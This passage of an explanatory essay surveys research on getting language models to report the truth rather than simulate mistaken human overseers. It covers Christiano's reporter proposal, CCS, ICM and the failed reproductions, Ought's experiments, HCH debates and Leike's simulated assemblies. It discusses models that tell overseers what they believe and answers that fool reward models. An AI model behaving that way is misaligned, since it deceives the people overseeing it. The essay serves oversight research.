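This only puts the truthful head on equal terms with the simulator. To favour the truthful head, Christiano adds a second, more careful way of labelling that uses more camera footage, several people's answers and help from AI. The developer includes some questions that an ordinary person gets wrong and the careful process gets right. A head that simulates an ordinary person now fits the labels badly. One that simulates the careful process fits them well, but Christiano supposes that it needs 2,000 bits. A network with two such heads would need about N + 2,000 bits, which is 1,000 more than the intended pair.

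He calls the assumptions behind this "somewhat-heroic". He worried most about the assumption that simulating the careful process takes more resources than simulating an ordinary person. Simulating an ordinary person efficiently may take equally complicated tricks, in which case the two simulators would need about the same resources.

In the last part of the scheme, the developer would avoid marking truthful answers wrong by judging only pairs of answers in which one is clearly worse. Otherwise, according to a comment on *A problem and three ideas*, the simulator would keep its advantage wherever the simple labels were wrong.

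Evan Hubinger worked through the proposal with Christiano. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, he identified many problems with it and patches for some of them. Christiano had already written in the original post that almost none of the specifics were likely to last.

### The case that truth is easier to learn

The argument from simplicity assumes that the translation rules are learned from scratch, but a pretrained language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, argue that pretrained models have rich representations of ideas such as mathematical correctness and truthfulness. Further training then mostly has to bring out what the models have already learned. In Christiano's terms, pretraining has supplied most of the 10,000 bits before anyone collects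 a label.

Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that a model would most naturally answer by translating its own understanding, but they wanted a method that would work even if it didn't.

But people wrote the text, so the same pretraining also gives a model a good idea of what people believe. The optimistic view holds only if truth is easier to pick out than belief wherever the two differ. That could well be the case for questions like "Is this sum right?", but it is less likely for something like the pattern in the floodgate motors, which nobody has described in words.

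### Early experiments with unreliable labels

In 2022, Collin Burns and others introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) and tested it on real models. CCS looks for truth in a model's internal activity without using labels. It adds "yes" to one copy of a claim and "no" to another, then searches for a direction in the model's activity along which the two copies get confident, opposite values, as true and false statements should.

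A person's beliefs are also consistent under negation, since someone who thinks a summary is faithful will deny that it is unfaithful. Sebastian Farquhar and others showed in 2023 that contrast-consistent search (CCS) could detect whether a claim agreed with a character in the prompt instead of whether it was correct.

In another paper, from 2023, Burns and others trained strong models on the labels of weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising a more capable AI. The strong models generally became more accurate than their supervisors, so they weren't copying every mistake. This is mildly encouraging, but a small model's errors may be much harder to imitate than a human misconception that appears all over the internet. The test therefore couldn't show whether a model would avoid simulating people.

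Alex Mallen and others built a more direct test, also in 2023. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question, then tried to read the correct answer from the models' internal activity, and often succeeded. The test could distinguish the truth from a particular person's false answers because the researchers had made them differ. However, they had added the errors to models that could already do the tasks, which probably made the knowledge easier to find than it would be in a model that had learned from mistaken people all along.

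### Training without human labels

Wen and colleagues avoid human labels altogether. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a set of examples itself and then trains the model on those labels. It looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × (sum of log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions).

The first part is high when the labels all seem to follow one idea, so that the model can guess any one of them from the rest. The second part penalises contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct. The number α sets the balance between the two parts. ICM starts with about eight random labels, then adds or changes one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score. To avoid getting stuck, it also sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score, mostly early on.

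The table gives the accuracy of Llama models trained on different labels, and of the best CCS probe. For the chatbot task, the correct labels were majority votes among four people, and the first column shows accuracy after training on one person's label per example.

| Task | Correct or human labels | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
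| Judging claims about common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Picking the better chatbot reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Picking which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | not tested |

These are impressive results, and Wen and colleagues say they doubted them at first. But most of the tasks can't distinguish a truthful reporter from a human simulator. A competent person can mark school maths, so a simulator of that person would do well. On the chatbot task, a human vote defines the right answer. The misconceptions task is more informative because a simulator of someone who shares the misconceptions would fail it, though a simulator of a well-informed person would still pass.

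The blog task comes closest to testing this. Five annotators guessed the author's gender correctly only 60% of the time, so a model that reproduced their answers should have scored about 60%. The model scored 80%, which shows that it can do something these people can't. But this is weak evidence about what happens when a model trains on human mistakes, because ICM gave the model no human answers to copy. The annotators may also have been guessing rather than sharing a firm false belief.

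Wen and colleagues then designed a task that they expected ICM to fail. They pretended to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, since a model's concept of good poetry doesn't favor poems about the sun. ICM finds whichever concept is most salient to the model, and its score doesn't require that concept to be the truth. ICM's labels also worked better for prompting than labels with the same number of random errors. This suggests that ICM's errors follow a pattern that makes sense to the model, and a widespread human misconception could be such a pattern.

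In their largest experiment, Wen and colleagues used ICM, an unsupervised method, to train a reward model, which they then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. An earlier version of the paper, which used the smaller Haiku 3.5, reported that the unsupervised assistant did better overall. Another of Anthropic's reward models did the scoring, so false but convincing answers could have scored well with it too.

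### Attempts to reproduce the results

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), ran ICM with the published code and the same settings. On the chatbot task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had finished 256 examples. On the blog task, accuracy reached about 65%, then fell to 60%. Other researchers reported similar problems to them. However, one of Wen's co-authors had reproduced the original findings with separate code and a different model, and the two teams share a member, so these failures seem more likely to mean that the method is fragile than that the original result is false.

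They also found that much simpler methods did nearly as well. On the chatbot task, showing the model a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of showing it several correctly labelled ones. For maths, they had the model label some examples, removed the contradictions and trained it on the result, which almost matched training on correct labels. So the benchmarks were easy to do well on, at least with training sets of a few thousand examples. With the full training sets, correct labels gave about ten points more, and the simple methods mostly gained nothing.

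The misconceptions task was also flawed, because ICM's consistency rule specified which claims had to share a label. If one claim in a group was obviously false, the rule led to the correct label for the others, whether or not the model could judge them itself. This weakens the result that looked most relevant to human misconceptions.

Shrivastava and colleagues warned that such methods might fail where a false human belief is both consistent and salient. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case. They gave Llama 3.1 8B maths problems, each with one right and one wrong solution, and added a statement that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The character was therefore right half the time, so a method that followed the character would do no better than guessing.

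Most methods lost more than ten percentage points when the distraction was somebody's opinion. Most lost less than five when one of the solutions had extra punctuation, and less than two when the tense changed. This suggests that an opinion is a particularly strong distraction.

In another test, Canavan and colleagues gave the model public statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning, with no correlation between the two, and asked it which statements were accurate. Nearly every method produced answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. The exception combined many weak signals from the model's internal activity, and even that method didn't work reliably on the other tests.

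Both experiments can separate truth from a specific alternative, which most of the earlier ones couldn't. They show that a method can pick up an opinion when the developer wants a fact. But the prompt stated the character's opinion, whereas a human simulator would have to work out the opinion itself. The methods also weren't learning from that character's mistaken labels.

Canavan and colleagues also tried the approach that Christiano and colleagues started with, training on easy questions in the hope that the model would answer hard ones truthfully. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 with the 8B version.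 When nearly all the training commands were safe, no other method scored above 0.75. These results give some support to the optimistic view, but people can also recognise these malicious commands, so a simulator might have done equally well.

They point out that in real use nobody has the correct labels, so a method could fail without anyone noticing. With the dam reports, a developer could look for such failures by planting contradictions. She would take reports with summaries that people had called faithful, alter a table in each annex to contradict the summary, and see whether the model's answers change. By Christiano's formula, a simulator of an overseer who never opens the annex would give the same answers as before, but a truthful reporter would change them. None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments included this check on a model trained on people's mistaken labels. The check would also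 cover only contradictions that a person knows how to write, whereas in the hardest cases the model relies on something people don't understand.

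## How predicted judgement differs from deliberating at length

A perfect simulator of an overseer who never opens the annex judges no better than she does, so most of the schemes described so far aim at what she would say after long thought. But she can't spend three days on every summary, and the quicker substitutes work differently from three days of reading, even when they produce the same number.

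### Four ways to get a three-day answer

A developer who wants the overseer's three-day judgement of the dam summary can wait while she does the reading, or he can use one of three substitutes.

| Procedure | What he can observe | What he can check | What changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reads for three days | Her answer and any notes she keeps | Her reasons, by questioning her or asking a second reader | She learns what to look for, in this report and the next |
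| A model predicts her final answer | One number | How close the model comes to her real three-day answers on a random sample | Nothing |
| Many copies of her work for ten minutes each and pass messages | Every question and reply | Each step separately | Messages accumulate, but every copy starts fresh |
| A model imitates the steps of her work | A written record of searches, notes and an answer | Quotations and calculations in the record | The notes grow, but the model's weights stay the same |

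When the overseer reads the report herself, what she learns one day changes what she does the next. On the first day, the summary might look fine. On the second, she notices that chapter 7 corrects a flood figure from chapter 3, so she goes back over all the figures she had skimmed, and by the third day she is at 20%.

A model that predicts her final answer skips all of this. Suppose it can't tell three summaries apart, and she would end up at 20% for one and 80% for the other two. To minimize its average squared error, the model should predict 60% for all three. That is right on average but at least 20 points from her answer on each one. Comparing its predictions with her real answers would show the developer how large the errors are, but not what she found in the report that the model missed.

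One of the copies might report the correction in chapter 7. The copy who asked then has to realise that it casts doubt on chapters that others have already approved. If she does, she can send new copies back to those chapters, and the group behaves much like the overseer on her second day. If she doesn't, probably nobody else has seen enough to notice.

To imitate the steps a person takes when judging a report, a developer would record what she opens, searches for and writes down, then train a model to produce similar records for new reports. Her notes leave out most of what she notices and dismisses, so the model has to learn from an incomplete record of the process. Someone also has to open the report to check whether an imitated remark like "chapter 7 agrees with this" is true.

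### Predicting slow judgements from quick guesses

Ought's project on slow judgements tested how well models could predict real people's final answers. Ought considered this similar to the first round of distillation, when the overseer has little help and the model mostly learns what she concludes by thinking. Ought wanted the models' stated confidence to be accurate even on unfamiliar questions, so that it could be used to decide when to ask a person.

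*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) used two kinds of question. Fermi questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, call for a rough estimate, and participants could not look anything up. The others were political statements that fact-checkers at PolitiFact had already rated. Participants could research these online before saying how likely each was to be true.

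Each person answered the same question up to three times. On Fermi questions, they had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 seconds to revise it, and then another 180. On political statements, the limits were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Even a "slow" judgement therefore took at most eight minutes, and people could stop sooner.

The Fermi data contained 18,577 judgements by 619 people on 2,379 questions. The fact-checking data contained 7,974 judgements by 594 people on 1,769 statements. The task was to predict the probability a particular person gave in her slow judgement. If she said 90% and the algorithm predicted 60%, the squared error was 0.3², or 0.09. The table shows the average squared error, so lower is better. "Few slow answers" means the researchers hid 97% of the slow judgements in the training data.

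| Prediction | Fermi, all slow answers | Fermi, few slow answers | Fact-checking, all slow answers | Fact-checking, few slow answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best algorithm | 0.098 | 0.112 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| The true answer, with certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| The average response, given the true answer | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

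These results are modest. Taking square roots gives a typical error that fell from 37 percentage points to 31 on Fermi questions and from 37 to 35 on political statements. When all the slow answers were available, the best algorithm pooled everyone's answers to the same question and ignored the question's wording and who was answering. It therefore couldn't predict anything about a question nobody had answered.

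Hiding most of the slow answers made the predictions surprisingly little worse. The best algorithm kept about 65% of its advantage over always guessing 50% on Fermi questions, and about 70% on political statements. This is partly because the quick and slow judgements were so similar, which Evans and colleagues list among the dataset's faults, so the result is weaker evidence that a developer could manage with only a few slow judgements.

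They concluded that the dataset was unlikely to be a good test of predicting slow judgements, for several reasons:

- Slow judgements were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped.
- Half the participants answered five questions or fewer, so differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. The best two-thirds might all have been equally skilled.
- The answers contained little information. People gave 95–100% on many easy questions and 50–55% on many hard ones.
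- Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, which was too few for an algorithm to learn from their wording which ones people would find difficult. The language models that the researchers tried were hard to train on so little data without overfitting.

They recommended tasks that need more research, where a little extra work gives a slightly better answer. They also recommended asking for responses richer than a single probability, such as a written review. They had started on such a task, asking researchers how useful they found machine-learning papers, but too few volunteers took part.

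Current language models would probably solve the last problem in the list, since they can read a political statement and often already know whether it is true. But they would still have to learn what a particular person will say about it after eight minutes. In the data, predicting the true answer with certainty did much worse than always guessing 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong. Even predicting the average response given the true answer, which no real algorithm could have known, improved on the best algorithm's fact-checking score by only 0.011.

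The approach assumes that a quick guess is a rough version of the slow judgement. Evans and colleagues compare human thinking to an algorithm that can be stopped at any time and gives a better answer the longer it runs. This comparison seems right when a summary gets the dam's height wrong, because the overseer might suspect the error within a minute. But it fails for the table in the annex, which the overseer would not discover through repeated quick looks.

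### Whether many short thinkers equal one long thinker

People often explain HCH as a substitute for one person thinking for a very long time. The question of whether it is one came up in an online discussion of researcher Ajeya Cotra's proposal to practise aligning models that already know more than their supervisors.

A critic compared the overseer to a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what she wants and her lawyer knows the law, but neither knows both. An owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually get a better contract than the two of them together. The critic had seen the same problem with product designers and engineers, and argued that people have faced it for centuries without finding a good solution.

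A defender of amplification answered that the business owner could do as well as the expert if she studied law for a year. Nobody can spend a year on each contract, but amplification might provide the same benefit with fewer resources. The critic objected that amplification adds people without giving any one of them more time. The defender accepted this, saying that the claim about long thinking was mainly an aid to intuition and that, for safety, it would be enough if a huge team of non-experts could match an expert.

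Another participant illustrated how a team could do this with the choice of where to buy a house. The buyer might consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and dozens of features of each neighbourhood, such as safety and price. With 200 cities, 30 neighbourhoods in each and 30 features, that makes 180,000 checks. At ten minutes each, they would take one person about 15 years of full-time work. Many copies could do them all at once and report to other copies, who would each judge one neighbourhood as a whole. A knockout comparison of the 6,000 neighbourhoods in pairs would then produce a winner in 13 rounds.

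The critic replied that this assumes questions like "How good is this proposed action?" can be split into parts of manageable size, and the defenders agreed that it does. The critic also pointed out that HCH is more like an infinite bureaucracy than a person, since nobody in it thinks for long.

By the end, the two sides mostly agreed about what HCH is but disagreed about how many problems can be split up as easily as buying a house. House-hunting splits up well because checking the crime rate in one neighbourhood doesn't change what to look for in the next. Drafting a contract is harder to split, because a clause about late payment may affect what the clause about termination should say. The dam report is somewhere in between. Copies could separately check each figure in the summary against the report, but deciding how much an omission matters requires some grasp of the whole argument.

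### Experiments on dividing up the thinking

Ought (2018) built two web apps for experiments with human participants. In Mosaic, participants answered questions by asking sub-questions. Relay was simpler and let them divide the work however they liked.

In a relay experiment from September to November 2018, each player worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then passed their code and notes to someone who hadn't seen the problem. The groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player recalled opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts and spending the full ten minutes reading it. The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. One of the organisers later said it was unclear whether the groups had struggled because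 of the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

Ought (2020) then tested whether people could judge an argument in pieces. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The claim passed only if every step did. The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgements.

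Without seeing any argument, participants guessed correctly on only 20 of 51 claims. With the full arguments and the most favourable way of combining judgements, the method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly, or 69%. It let through few false claims, as 10 of the 11 it accepted were true, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Arguments had 4.2 steps on average, so if steps pass or fail independently, a pass rate of about 81% for each step of a sound argument would produce this rejection rate.

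Ought chose how to combine the judgements after seeing the data. With two other settings, accuracy dropped to 59% and 55%, because judges disagreed widely about the same steps. It's also unclear whether splitting an argument further helped. Shorter arguments, which supported the claim directly with quotations, reached 65% with their own best setting, and the experiment was too small to show whether the difference from 69% was due to chance.

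The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, partly because one of them had graduated from college. But the evidence was scattered over a text of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could quote only about 200 characters of it. Some true claims failed for a similar reason, since a reviewer might make a film sound good over a whole paragraph without saying so in any one sentence.

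The same thing could easily happen with the dam report if its authors express doubt through tone and emphasis. Larger arguments might fix this. Ought expected five-level arguments to settle more claims reliably than two-level ones, and hoped that methods like this could eventually judge claims about whole collections of books. Some supporters of amplification think it could work even if nobody ever shows that people with ten minutes each can solve a textbook's hardest exercise without having read the book. They expect the real system to use far larger trees and automate much of the work. They may be right, but if so, failed experiments with people are only weak evidence against amplification.

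The research group EleutherAI later split nested arithmetic expressions into steps for GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. With one level of nesting, the model got 66% right when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels, the figures were 17% and 2%. Working in steps helped a lot at every level, but accuracy still fell sharply as nesting increased, because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. Current models are far better at arithmetic, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

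An experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to measuring how far help can replace time. Participants had five minutes to answer a multiple-choice question about a 5,000-word story, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. In some trials, they could chat with a language model that was given the whole story. By weighted majority vote, four participants answered 50% of the questions correctly without the model and 86% with it. The published figure for people with no time limit is 93.5%, so the model's help made up a little over four-fifths of the accuracy lost to the time limit.

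Participants often asked the model for a quotation and then searched the story for it, which let them check its answers without reading the whole story. This worked less well for questions of interpretation, such as the story's message, where the model was more likely to make things up.

On a second set of questions, from academic and professional exams, some participants found it useful to reset the model before asking about each possible answer, and took inconsistent replies as a warning. This is a small version of consulting several copies of a model with no shared conversation. Help from the model raised the vote's accuracy from 66% to 78%, but participants also became overconfident. When the vote's confidence was at its maximum, which counted as 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

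Bowman and colleagues present this as a first demonstration, and it has clear weaknesses. Each task used only 100 questions per condition. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which an overseer of a more capable model would not. The researchers also excluded one of the five participants in each task for doing too well without help, because the experiment required people who knew less than the model.

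### What a person learns along the way

A person who studies something for long enough becomes able to understand things she couldn't have understood at the start. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes argues that a model can't pick up this ability by imitating people, which is part of his reason for doubting amplification and distillation.

Byrnes uses "continual learning" to mean acquiring new ways of thinking and building further ones on top of them, not just keeping track of new facts. His example is a program that starts by playing the video game Breakout at random and improves over a million rounds of training. A second network is trained on all of this to predict the program's next move. The developer then freezes the second network's weights and lets it play. Byrnes thinks it could copy how the program plays at a particular stage, but not continue to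 improve as the program would have. The program improved by repeatedly changing its weights. The frozen network would have to reproduce all those changes in its activations, and he doesn't think any practical network could.

Byrnes also imagines a language model trained only on text from before the invention of linear algebra. Someone puts a linear algebra textbook in its prompt and asks it hard questions that go beyond the book. He predicts it would fail, because eigenvectors make no sense to a reader who doesn't yet understand matrices, and the model has to make sense of the whole book again every time it writes a word. A person would need weeks or months with the same book, but the early chapters would change how she read the later ones. He acknowledges that nobody has run this experiment.

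Byrnes's critics reply that a model that writes out its reasoning can read it back, so it could explain a new idea to itself in terms it finds easy to understand. They add that further training could reward it for writing useful explanations and for trying another when one fails. Byrnes answers that the textbook already contains good explanations, and that the model's own notes are just more text it has to read as if for the first time.

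Other critics suggest changing the weights, for example by regularly training the model on its own notes. Researchers have also trained networks that convert a document directly into small changes to a language model's weights. Byrnes doesn't rule out that someone will invent real continual learning, but he argues that the learning would then come from the code that updates the weights, not from imitating a person.

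A third reply to Byrnes is that ten years ago, his argument would have seemed to show that no model could imitate an expert working for eight hours in an unfamiliar codebase. Models can now do this fairly well. Byrnes responds that this isn't learning in his sense, because a person who had read as much code as these models have could do such tasks by combining things she already knew.

Byrnes's argument is about models with frozen weights, but it also applies to the copies in HCH. If none of them knows linear algebra and each has ten minutes, none can use notes that take a month to understand, no matter how many copies wrote them. Christiano's definition of considered judgement gives each copy a few days, which is enough for a dam report but not for a new field of science.

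One solution is to split the work so finely that nobody has to understand it, as when each person carries out one step of a computer program. The group could then answer a question about eigenvectors correctly without any member knowing what an eigenvector is. But someone would first have to find the right program, and an overseer who can't understand the answer would have to trust it.

The objection seems fairly weak for the dam summary. In three days the overseer learns mostly facts about one report, plus some sense of what to look for, and most of that would fit in her notes. The objection is stronger when the supervised model is doing research that depends on concepts nobody has explained yet.

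### What "considered at length" leaves open

Christiano's approval-directed agent acts on the rating a person would give if she considered an action at length. One objection is that this description leaves out much of the difficulty. A developer has to specify how the person would reflect, and needs an accurate picture of her as she is now as a starting point. People can also disagree about how to reflect. One overseer might want to spend a year talking to engineers, while another might worry that the engineers would talk her out of her doubts.

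A defender of the idea replied that the developer doesn't need a theory of reflection. It should be enough to collect examples of what people approved after thinking carefully, and train a model to predict that approval in the usual way. If the predictions were somewhat wrong, the agent would perform worse, but the defender didn't expect it to act against the person's interests, because the training doesn't select the agent for getting the highest possible rating.

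The first part of this reply works for periods of reflection a developer can record. If he collects judgements that took three days, then "at length" means three days, under whatever conditions he provided. He can't collect examples of what someone concludes after a thousand years. The second part is less convincing if the agent picks the top-rated action from many options, since it would then tend to pick actions the model has overrated.

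It isn't clear what it would mean for a person to think for thousands of years. One participant in the discussion of Cotra's proposal said that HCH at least turns the idea into a definite procedure. The participant added that we shouldn't assume the procedure would preserve the person's values, but that we shouldn't assume this of a human who lived for 10,000 years either.

HCH starts with a procedure, and its supporters then have to argue that the answers would be wise. Coherent extrapolated volition instead starts with the desired result, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. This describes a good answer directly but doesn't give a method for finding it.

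In *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed making progress towards that ideal by having language models simulate a group of people deliberating about values. He pointed out that systems like ChatGPT already face questions such as whether to refuse a request for a racist joke or what to say about abortion. He expected them to become involved in much harder decisions, such as which research to pursue and which drugs are safe to approve.

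Simulating a group raises problems that don't come up with a single overseer. The group has to be representative, and whoever writes the question can influence the result. One suggestion is to build the standards for real citizens' assemblies into the prompts. The simulated members would have to start from solid information, decide which values matter most, consider a wide range of solutions, and weigh the pros and cons of each.

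Instructions like these can make a simulated discussion look well run, but they don't ensure that its members think as real people would. The digital twins described earlier gave answers that varied less than people's on almost every question. A simulated assembly with the same fault would probably reach agreement too easily and lose minority views. People in a real assembly also change their minds as they listen to each other. A model trained on what they said beforehand would have to predict those changes without any examples of them.

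Leike presents his proposal as something developers could build in the medium term that would greatly improve on the current situation, so it doesn't have to match an ideal assembly to be worthwhile. A developer could test it by holding real assemblies on a random sample of the questions and comparing their conclusions with the simulated ones. Real assemblies might also disagree with each other, so the developer would need to hold at least two on each sampled question to know how much disagreement to expect.
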